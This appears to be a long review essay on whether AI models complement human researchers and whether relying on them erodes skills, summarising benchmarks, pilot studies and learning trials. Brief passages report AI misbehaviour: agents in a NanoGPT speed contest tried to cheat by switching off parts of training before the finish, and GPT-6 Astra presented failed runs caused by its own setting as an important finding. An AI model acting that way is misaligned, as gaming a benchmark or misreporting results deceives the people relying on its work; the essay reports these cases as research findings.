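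METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a design that avoids the problem of people choosing their own tasks by giving everyone the same one. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model (adapting a trained model to a new purpose) run faster. They were randomly assigned to work with Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both Anthropic models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

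This was a pilot on one task. Comparing two assistants also measures how much the better assistant helps, but not how much the person adds. If a person with Fable 5 needs half the time, that could be because they work well together or because Fable 5 does nearly everything.

### Experts and models on the same research problems

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) is the most careful comparison so far of human and AI researchers. They wanted to measure research taste, which they define as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their benchmark tests the last two skills on eight problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model or predicting which answers people will prefer.

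Jaffe and Sherburn separated designing experiments from programming them, because a good designer may be a slow programmer. The researcher, a person or a model, described each experiment in words, and an AI coder wrote the program, ran it and reported the result. The coder was always Opus 4.8, and it was blinded to whether the researcher was a person or a model. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, and 120 hours in all.

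Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became its standard. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

The score is a *compute multiplier*. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a result and the model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

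| Who designed the experiments | Who wrote the code | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best expert on each problem | Opus 4.8 | 1 | |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8, as a separate agent | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 |
| Opus 4.8 | The same agent | 0.80 | 0.38 to 1.80 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 |

The experts in the first row were also working with AI. They decided what to try, and a model did it. Many researchers hope to settle into this arrangement. Replacing the expert with Opus 4.8 made the results slightly worse, if it made any difference at all, but replacing the expert with Opus 5.5 made them clearly better. Opus 5.5 declined one of the eight problems, but its multiplier barely changed (2.25) when Jaffe and Sherburn dropped that problem for everybody.

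If anything, the comparison favored the experts, because it set the best of at least two human attempts against the average of six attempts by the model. The average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5, including the chip and the coder, and $9,123 for an expert, most of it salary.

However, Jaffe and Sherburn designed the problems to be easy to score, which helps the models. Each came with a scoring program that usually ran in under ten minutes. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the fall could be chance, and the experts never attempted this harder version, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done. Still, the result suggests that models do considerably worse when they have to work out what counts as progress, as scientists usually do.

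The models were also worse than the experts at telling real improvements from random variation. Training the same system twice with different random starting values gives slightly different scores. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any smaller improvement. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time, and it hardly ever dropped an idea halfway through.

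Originality didn't distinguish the experts' submissions from the AI's. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort the experts' submissions and 540 of the AI submissions by how new their methods were. It found none in either group with a component that didn't already exist in the literature. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% altered a known component. Problems that have to be finished in 40 hours of computing may not require inventions.

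The study had no group in which an expert and Opus 5.5 designed experiments together. The experts' habit of measuring noise might make such a pair better than the model alone. But a laboratory might get some of the same benefit more cheaply by changing the model's set-up, which would leave the expert with less to add. When Jaffe and Sherburn forced Opus 5.0 to think more between experiments, it began to write down numerical predictions in advance and list conditions under which it would stop a run. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the interval includes zero, and the total cost rose by 53%.

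### Work that nobody can score automatically

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Reviewers judged the results by the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

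The models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 did not repeat experiments in TasteVal, which carries a similar risk because a lucky run can look like a real improvement.

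Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the staff standard on any task. Fable 5.2 came closest, 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, but on the research tasks, models tended to settle for their first attempt, recycle existing ideas and miss the most important findings. They also rated their own work higher than better work done by people, so asking a model to review its own output would not have solved the problem.

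This is good evidence that people still have something to add in work of this kind, but the choice of tasks makes the test harsh on models. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that models can do, the models will always fail the remaining ones. A score of 65% also doesn't measure how long it takes to fix the result. A researcher who can correct the model's draft of a day's work in an hour saves most of the day, but one who has to start again saves no time.

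Judgement about which projects are worth doing is harder to test, because researchers disagree about it themselves. Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, in which models predict which proposal experienced researchers preferred. At first, one group's ratings predicted another researcher's preference only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Anthropic then had the raters discuss their scores and kept the pairs on which they were confident. It estimates that other researchers agree with the final labels 77% of the time. The best model it tested, Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time. So models are behind people here, but the benchmark includes only pairs on which the raters were confident.

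Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, argues that AI still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but that these gaps are harder to describe because simple errors and invented facts no longer explain them. If Mollick is right, the model in the example makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are harder for its human partner to tell from its correct answers. Anybody can look up an invented reference, but it takes an expert to notice that a first idea is merely adequate or that a plausible reading comes from a faulty experiment.

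### Who did what in the results of 2026

AI's best-known scientific results of 2026 came from very different arrangements between researchers and AI. In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK. HAWK was a proposed American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, which is strong evidence that the attack works.

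In November, Google DeepMind announced that its agents had, within weeks, found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old version of a widely used encryption method. One gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other makes it easier to break 1024-bit keys in bulk. Human experts guided the agents, Digg reported in *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026).

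People contributed least in the third case. Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computers by the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had conjectured that quantum computers have no exponential advantage on most random inputs when the task is to answer a yes-or-no question after reading as little of the data as possible.

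| Result | What people did | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK | One researcher worked with the model | Found the attack in 60 hours |
| Two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA | Experts guided the agents | Found the weaknesses within weeks |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | Posed the problem, built the system and studied the finished proof | Found the proof by the third day |

The problems in the table differ too much to show a progression from partnership to independence. The proof came with a certificate from Lean, so both the system and later readers could check the work. A human expert has less to contribute to a search when a computer can reject every wrong answer. Cryptographers can often test an attack on smaller keys, but they still need to estimate the computing resources it would need against real ones.

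The word "guided" is also vague, since it could mean that an expert chose the target, or that the expert supplied the key idea and the agents did the calculations. The difference matters in Hsu's physics paper, where the model proposed the test only after a sizeable hint. None of the three cases has a published comparison with the same system working without the people, so they show what each combination achieved but not what each partner added.

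The Erdős problems, a long list of similar problems in mathematics, could provide better evidence than individual successes. But the figure of about fifty solutions that Tao gave in March counts every problem AI had helped to solve, whether a model found an old theorem or wrote the proof. Tao's public list of AI contributions to these problems separates solutions by AI alone from those involving people. Comparing the two groups still can't settle whether partnerships do better, because people choose which problems to work on with a model. If they choose the hard ones, partnerships will have the lower success rate even if people add a great deal.

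In one optimization contest, participants compete to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people had put about $250,000 worth of work into the contest, and measured how much one could spend on an AI agent before people became the cheaper way to make progress. The Decoder reports that this was only a few thousand dollars. It also reports that agents working alone barely improved the record and tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. This suggests that agents make the early gains cheaply and people remain useful for the later, harder ones. The models tested were older, up to Opus 4.8, so the result may not hold for current ones.

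### What happened in chess

People usually cite chess as a precedent for a lasting partnership between humans and AI, and also for a temporary one. Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he played Veselin Topalov in a match where each player could consult a chess program during the game. People later called such pairs centaurs. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, two American amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded in his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that a good method for working with the machine mattered more than the strength of either partner.

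The amateurs' skill was knowing when to overrule the programs. They knew which program to trust in each kind of position and, when two programs disagreed, where to make them search deeper. Teams of people and engines still had an edge in 2014, when they won 53 games in the Freestyle Battle tournament and engines playing alone won 42, according to Kevin Kelly's *The Inevitable* (2016). That edge disappeared over the next few years, so people with engines stayed ahead of engines alone for fifteen to twenty years after Deep Blue.

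As in the worked example, the partnership ended mainly because engines improved until positions in which a person was right and the engine wrong became very rare, and nobody could reliably recognize them. A partner also can't add much to an engine that hardly ever loses when perfect play leads to a draw. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days for each move, almost every top-level game now ends in a draw.

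Research differs from chess in ways that should help the human researcher. The rules of chess never change, every game has a clear result, and an engine can play millions of games against itself. A biologist's experiment takes weeks and may not answer the question, and there is no sign of a limit to what research can discover. But research problems that can be scored quickly and reliably look a lot like chess. TasteVal uses problems like these, and the experts' advantage over the model on them disappeared within a few model releases.

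### Will the partnership last?

The best argument that partnerships will last is that the tests on which AI beats experts leave out a large part of research. People wrote TasteVal's problems, spending about 30 hours on each, and decided what would count as a good answer. Jaffe and Sherburn say they did not measure skill at choosing problems worth solving. Their problems also involve no coordination with other researchers and need only one chip. Models still fall short on Epoch's tasks, which require deciding what matters and whether a result is real.

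For complementarity, the person's involvement has to improve the result. People may always decide what is worth knowing, but this is a weaker argument because a person can choose a question without helping to answer it. A patient who asks for a cure for migraine, for example, does not help to find one.

The gaps are closing quickly, which supports the view that partnership is temporary. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Hiding the scoring method roughly halved Opus 5.0's multiplier, which at that rate equals about three months of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, its median date for AI far beyond human ability moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. Hong and colleagues expect people at Epoch to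 hand over tasks gradually, each one once a model can do it to the required standard.

Some other measures are improving more slowly. Judged only by the quality of the final result, regardless of computing time, models' scores on TasteVal have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Models are also improving slowly at predicting the outcomes of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on 1,173 experiments, comparing the models' errors with those of a naive guess that the next score would equal the last one, and with the unavoidable error from random variation. The best models have closed half the gap between the two, and at the present rate they would close 90% of it in about October 2030.

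The evidence seems to favour the view that partnership is temporary for problems with a quick, reliable score, and already ending for many of them. People still add something to work without such a score, but nobody has shown that this will last. Models' weaknesses in that work, such as relying on a first attempt or failing to repeat an experiment, look like ordinary bad habits that developers may well train away. The strongest reason to expect partnerships to last longer in science than in chess is that developers have fewer clear results to train on.

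Even where an expert improves the result, the improvement has to be worth more than what else the money could buy. Jaffe and Sherburn valued an expert's time at $119 an hour, so two and a half hours cost slightly more than a second complete attempt by Opus 5.5. If a program can score the results, a laboratory can run the model twice and keep the better attempt, and an expert would have to add a lot in an afternoon to do better. Otherwise, somebody has to recognize which attempt is better, and Epoch's results suggest that models aren't yet good at that.

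## Do people lose skills when AI does part of their work?

Researchers learn to tell a good attempt from a mediocre one mostly by making attempts of their own. If a model makes the attempts instead, experienced researchers may lose this judgement and beginners may never develop it. Most experiments on this question tested people learning something new, so they are evidence about whether people fail to acquire skills. There is much less evidence about whether experienced people lose skills they already have.

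### How help could weaken a skill

Suppose the postdoctoral researcher in the antibiotic laboratory fits a growth curve and gets an absurd result. She checks the formula, then the raw data, and after an hour discovers that the instrument records time in minutes while her script expects hours. Next time she will probably check the units early. If she gives the problem to a model instead, it may fix the script in seconds. The curve will be just as good, but she won't have practiced finding the fault herself.

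Psychologists distinguish *performance*, how well people do during practice, from *learning*, the change that remains after a delay and without help. Recalling a fact, monitoring one's progress and correcting one's mistakes make practice slower and more frustrating but often make learning last longer, as Fan (2026) explains in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. Psychologists call such obstacles *desirable difficulties*. A tool that removes them can raise output while reducing learning. Established skills need practice too. Pilots in automated cockpits lose some of the flying skills they seldom use, especially mental ones such as navigation, according to research that Trattner (2026) cites in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*.

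Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest that the loss could make itself worse. After a model has answered in seconds, working alone may feel slower and harder than before, so people are more tempted to ask again. People who rarely work alone may also lose their sense of what they can do and give up sooner. Liu and colleagues offer these as possible explanations for their results and did not test them.

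People may not notice that they are losing skills, because easy practice feels productive. Tim Requarth, in The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind*, describes an experiment in which people learned to identify painters' styles much better when they studied the painters in mixed order. Yet 78% thought that studying one painter at a time had worked as well or better.

### Trials in which people learned less

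Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a randomized trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The trial covered about fifty classes and four ninety-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised mathematics with GPT Base, which behaved like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. A third group had no AI.

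| Group | Grades in practice, against no AI | Exam grades without AI, against no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No detectable difference |

Both tools used the same model, so the harm seems to have come from the kind of help GPT Base gave. GPT Tutor's restriction removed the harm but didn't raise exam scores. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students using GPT Tutor did more than twice as well in practice as students without AI, but only matched them on the exam. Practice grades were a poor guide to learning with either tool.

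Programmers learning a new tool are closer to researchers. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 of them, more than half with at least seven years of experience. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half could ask an assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*

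The AI group did not finish significantly faster, although everyone in it completed both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI did not. The gap on the quiz was largest in debugging (finding and diagnosing errors). The people without AI had run into more errors while they worked and fixed them on their own.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted its members by how they had used the assistant.

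| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
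| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so more able or more curious programmers may simply have asked better questions. The worst scores still fit the proposed mechanism, because the people who got them handed over to the AI the work that taught the others to debug. They were also the slowest, so their lower scores did not come with faster work.

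Liu and colleagues tested whether AI help also makes people less persistent. They recruited 1,222 American adults online for three trials. In each trial, one group could consult GPT-5, which already had the answers, on the first problems in a series. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone worked on the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem.

| Trial | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
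|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, better design (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for skipping in the second trial. The gap in the first trial is probably too large, though, because Liu and colleagues left out anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. This removed 26% of the people without AI but only 3% of those with it, since weak participants could get their answers from GPT-5. About 44 people therefore stayed in the AI group who would have been excluded without it. If none of them solved any of the final problems, the rest of the AI group averaged about 75%, the same as the people who never had AI. In the second trial, Liu and colleagues screened people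 before anyone had AI, and the gap was six points.

In that second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints and 89% for the few who hadn't used the AI at all. Asking for answers may not have caused the lower scores. The people who hadn't used the AI had worked alone, like the control group, yet they outscored the control group by 12 points. They were probably better at fractions or keener to begin with, even though a short pretest had found no significant difference. The same may be true of the people who asked for hints.

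Participants' pay in the fraction trials did not depend on correct answers, and ten minutes is a short time to lose an ability learned at school. These results seem to be better evidence that AI help temporarily reduces people's effort than that it destroys their skill.

### A puzzle experiment with a price on help

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 adults arrange six objects in the order that five clues implied. They randomly assigned people to have no help, cheap help or more expensive help. Everyone worked alone first, then for twenty minutes under their assigned condition, then alone again. The help came from a simulated AI that revealed the position of one object per request and was never wrong.

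| Group | Rise in correctly placed objects per minute, from first phase to last |
|---|---|
| No help | 1.95 |
| Expensive help | 1.66 |
| Cheap help | 1.32 |

All three groups improved, the group with no help most and the group with cheap help least, as one would expect if help replaced practice. But the difference between those two groups was significant only by a lax statistical test, and all three groups were equally accurate at the end. People who had cheap help were slower, taking about 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for those who had none.

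Wu and colleagues also report that people who had asked for help did worse afterwards than people who hadn't, placing 3.42 objects a minute compared with 3.86. This comparison is not randomized, because 33 of the 75 people who never asked for help could have asked but chose not to, and they may have found the puzzles easier.

To allow for such differences, Wu and colleagues fitted a model in which a person's gain in skill is 0.67 − 0.53*θ* + 0.125*s*. Here *θ* is the person's starting ability and *s* is the share of time they worked before asking for help, both measured relative to the average. People who started out weaker gained more, as did people who worked longer on their own first. One extra minute of independent work out of the twenty went with 1.5% better accuracy and 2.5% faster answers. The evidence that independent work goes with larger gains is thin, since the 95% interval for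 the coefficient of *s* runs from 0.002 to 0.246. The number of requests did not predict the gain, which suggests that asking late matters more than asking rarely.

### Months instead of minutes

Most of these trials tested people straight after they had used AI, so they provide little evidence about lasting effects. In a trial with 120 undergraduates that Fan describes, Barcaui (2025) gave a surprise test 45 days after the students had studied. Those who had unrestricted use of a chatbot while studying scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. In a non-randomized study, Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. Trattner reports that homework scores rose after students adopted AI, while closed-book exam scores fell.

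Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for the same pattern in ten years of data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require them to manipulate a plot on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, college students' time on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. No such gap in response times appeared in supervised tests.

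Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at supervised questions about material the students should have retained. The odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems, with a 95% interval from 2% to 44%. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%. A change in the curriculum or in the kind of student would not easily explain both the fall and the rise. Still, nobody observed the students using AI, and the estimate for supervised tests rests on only about 6,700 answers.

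### Trials that found no loss, or a gain

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI helped people learn. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly chose who could use AI, and about 70% of those students used it. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the group allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points above the other group's 56.3%. A week later, it still scored 3.9 points above the other group's 50%, and it wrote better essays without AI.

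Contractor and Reyes's result may differ from Shen and Tamkin's partly because the participants had different goals. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and that their pay depended on how well they did. Shen and Tamkin paid programmers a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could.

The studies also differed in whether AI replaced the work being tested. Students without AI spent over half their study time writing, and those with AI moved about five percentage points of theirs from writing to reading and searching, which are good preparation for a test of facts and concepts. The programmers handed coding and debugging to AI, and their quiz tested debugging. This explanation also fits the Turkish trial, where students let GPT Base solve the kind of problem that was on the exam.

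Contractor and Reyes also asked students how much AI had changed their scores. Students who had used it estimated the change fairly accurately, while those who had not used it overestimated the benefit. Shen and Tamkin's programmers seem to have had some idea of the effect, because those with AI rated their own learning lower than those without it rated theirs. So people may notice a loss of learning more often than the experiment with the painters suggests.

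AI has helped most clearly when its designers set it up to teach. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes an autumn 2023 study of fewer than 200 physics students, who learned more than twice as much with an AI tutor as in class, and in less time. The classes already used active learning, so they were a strong baseline.

Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues (2026) of patent lawyers who used an AI drafting assistant. Senior lawyers' unaided work was better afterward, but junior lawyers' was not. Perhaps the seniors knew enough to see why a suggested draft was better than their own. Go professionals also improved after superhuman programs appeared, and they still had to play their games without help.

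### Experienced doctors

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres who were already skilled at colonoscopy, which uses a camera to examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Each had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced an AI system that marks possible adenomas on the screen, and the doctors had it on some days but not on others.

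*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI system arrived. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This observational study compared two periods, so differences in season, patient mix or something else may explain part of the fall. The study also can't distinguish a loss of skill from a loss of attention. A doctor used to waiting for marks on the screen may look less carefully without them, and might recover within days of giving up the system.

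In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested whether any loss of skill remains after doctors stop using AI. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. In this Norwegian trial, 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with an AI system, and the researchers measured how often they found a growth of at least five millimetres.

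| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Inexperienced doctors appeared to improve, but the gain disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, some of whom did only a few examinations in the last phase. For experienced doctors, the result is compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a growth, but not with the 31% fall in Poland.

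Both results can be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the loss of skill may wear off. The system also didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors even while it was on, so they may never have relied on it and may have lost no skill.

Over longer periods, people can forget skills. Scientific American describes a study of accountants who had used automated software, though not AI, for more than a decade. When they lost the software, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks.

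### Do these results apply to researchers?

There are almost no studies of skill loss in scientists. Requarth looked for direct evidence of what happens to working scientists who hand their writing to AI and concluded that there isn't any. He doubts there ever will be, because nobody could assign enough established scientists to either write their own grants or leave the writing to AI, and then follow them for a decade. The trial in which teams using ChatGPT found fewer errors in published papers comes closest, but it measured how well they worked with AI, not whether they had lost skills.

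The existing trials could understate skill loss among researchers, who may delegate a task for years instead of half an hour. Shen and Tamkin expect more harm from AI agents than from the chat assistant they tested, because writing a question at least makes people think about the task. The trials could also overstate skill loss, because researchers usually want to understand their subject and their reputations suffer when they get it wrong, whereas people earning a flat fee for an online experiment have little reason to care.

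Experience in general doesn't seem to protect people. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers who worked without AI scored higher than those who used it at every level of experience. Fan points out that whether someone is a learner depends on the subject. A professor who takes up a new sequencing method is a beginner at analysing its data, and a doctoral student is a beginner at most things. Researchers change methods often, so results about beginners apply to them more often than their job titles suggest.

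The only long-run data on a demanding intellectual skill come from competitive programming. Fan cites a study in which practice that appeared to rely on AI predicted smaller gains for people who substituted AI for their own work, but not for people who used it as a complement. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that competitive programmers' practice has changed between cohorts in a way consistent with AI help, but does not establish that AI caused the change.

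### Is writing part of thinking?

Scientists disagree about whether writing only reports ideas or also helps produce them. Requarth gives the example of a scientist writing an aims page, the part of a grant application that states what the project will do. The plan seems clear until the scientist tries to write it down, and after an hour of rearranging sentences they realize that the reasoning has a gap.

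According to one theory, much of what people understand is implicit, and they can't inspect it until they put it into words. Writing turns a vague intuition into a definite claim, which the writer can compare with other claims and with what they meant. Decades of research support a version of this theory for students, who learn more when they write about material than when they only study it.

People who worry less about AI reply that the benefit of writing may come from expressing an idea in any form that others can challenge. If so, defending a plan at a laboratory meeting would work as well, and so would the long walks on which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed their ideas about how people make decisions. A scientist who argued a plan through with a model might even keep the benefit while the model wrote the prose.

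Contractor and Reyes's trial counts against the strongest version of the case for writing, since students who wrote less and read more learned more. But learning established facts about gene editing is different from working out a new argument, which is when writing should matter most. The few students who had AI draft their essays also had no advantage in essay quality a week later, when they wrote alone.

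Requarth used to advise scientists to give AI the pointless struggle and keep the useful kind. He now doubts that they can tell the two apart. An aims page may be going badly because the writer is tired, can't find the right words or has made a mistake in reasoning, and all three feel the same. The writer learns the cause only afterwards, too late to decide whether to ask a model. Requarth thinks experience doesn't help much, because expertise in neuroscience doesn't make people experts at observing their own minds.

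### Skills worth losing

People don't necessarily need to keep every skill. Few scientists can calculate a square root by hand, and this hasn't harmed science. Satellite navigation has made people worse at finding their way, but most seem content with the tradeoff. Writing fluent prose and remembering a programming language's syntax might also become skills that people can do without.

One test of whether a skill is worth keeping, from Autor and Manyika, is whether people are the last safeguard against the tool's mistakes. A calculator almost never makes a mistake, and a rough estimate will catch most typing errors. A language model can choose a statistical test that looks reasonable but is wrong, and only somebody who could have chosen the right one will notice. Shen and Tamkin used this reasoning to design their quiz. They tested reading code, debugging and concepts, which people need to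 supervise a model, and left out writing code because a programmer can correct faulty syntax with a quick search.

It also matters whether the skill is part of another skill that people still use. Liu and colleagues make this point in response to the comparison with calculators. A calculator can handle fractions, but a student who never understands them will struggle with algebra. Similarly, a biologist could safely forget how to compute a standard deviation by hand, but not what it measures, because they need that knowledge to judge whether two groups differ.

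Researchers have less need to check a model's work as models improve, because people who overrule a model that is nearly always right usually make the result worse. They will need foundational knowledge for longer, since they still have to understand a subject well enough to ask a sensible question about it. Writing is harder to classify because a single sentence can require both skills worth keeping and skills worth giving up. Correcting its grammar takes little thought about the argument, but choosing the right verb may require deciding whether one thing caused another.

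### Which uses preserved skill?

Several trials tested AI that makes people do more of the work. Fan describes one by Kumar and colleagues (2026) in which 968 people practised empathic communication while the AI assessed and guided them. They improved by nearly a full standard deviation, a very large effect. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee. According to FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor*, students learned slightly more when an AI tutor took them through their mistakes and they then had to get the same kind of problem right three times in a row.

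| Use of AI | Setting | Result without AI | Who decided on the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person practises, AI assesses | Empathic communication | Large gain | Researchers |
| Explanation of mistakes, then three correct answers in a row | School mathematics | Slight gain | Researchers |
| Hints instead of solutions | School mathematics | No detectable loss | Researchers |
| Questions about concepts only | Programming | 65%, against 67% with no AI | Users |
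| Solutions on request | School mathematics | Exam grades 17% lower | Researchers |
| AI writes or debugs the code | Programming | 24% to 39%, against 67% with no AI | Users |
| AI drafts the essay | Undergraduate study | No advantage in essay quality after a week | Users |

The most trustworthy results come from studies in which researchers assigned people a way of using AI, because people who choose a demanding way may differ from those who choose an easy one. Even these studies don't show that a more demanding way is always better. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, which Fan also describes, Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of AI feedback. Students who received only questions to reflect on revised their work 12.1% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who also received direct advice, perhaps because beginners don't know what to do with a question.

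Researchers could adapt these methods without special software. The postdoctoral researcher with the absurd growth curve could write down what she thinks is wrong before she asks the model, then compare its diagnosis with hers. This takes a few minutes and preserves some of the practice. According to Requarth, Harvard researchers tested a similar rule in 2021 with software that made people commit to an answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. People were less likely to rely on the AI when they shouldn't have, though the study did not measure learning. They also gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings, so researchers who can switch such a feature off probably will.

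## How do new researchers learn if AI does the beginner's tasks?

Doctoral students have mostly got their practice from work their supervisors needed done, such as reading forty papers on a new topic, cleaning measurements or proving a lemma (a minor result that a larger proof depends on). The students worked slowly and made mistakes, which their supervisors corrected. Now a supervisor can give the same work to a model and have it back that afternoon.

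### What a beginner's task teaches

*Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Koberda, 2026) describes a doctorate as an apprenticeship. Students work through examples, fail at problems and talk to people with more experience. Over several years they learn to tell a strong argument from a weak one, and an obstacle that needs a new idea from one that only needs patience. Hardly anybody teaches this judgement directly, and students mostly pick it up from the work itself. Castellacci and colleagues point out that a doctoral student's training consists of writing, reviewing the literature and analysing data.

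*Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) gives an example from social science. To estimate the effect of a policy, researchers often compare the change over time in places that adopted it with the change in places that didn't. The method works only if both groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy. A student who has worked through a difficult case by hand can see when an AI agent has misapplied the test for parallel trends. Learning only to run the software package, which the agent can already do, doesn't give a student that ability.

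Koberda distinguishes *premature offloading*, in which people delegate a task that would have taught them a skill they need, from *productive offloading*, in which they delegate only drudgery. Asking AI for the same plotting script can be productive for a postdoctoral researcher and premature for a new doctoral student.

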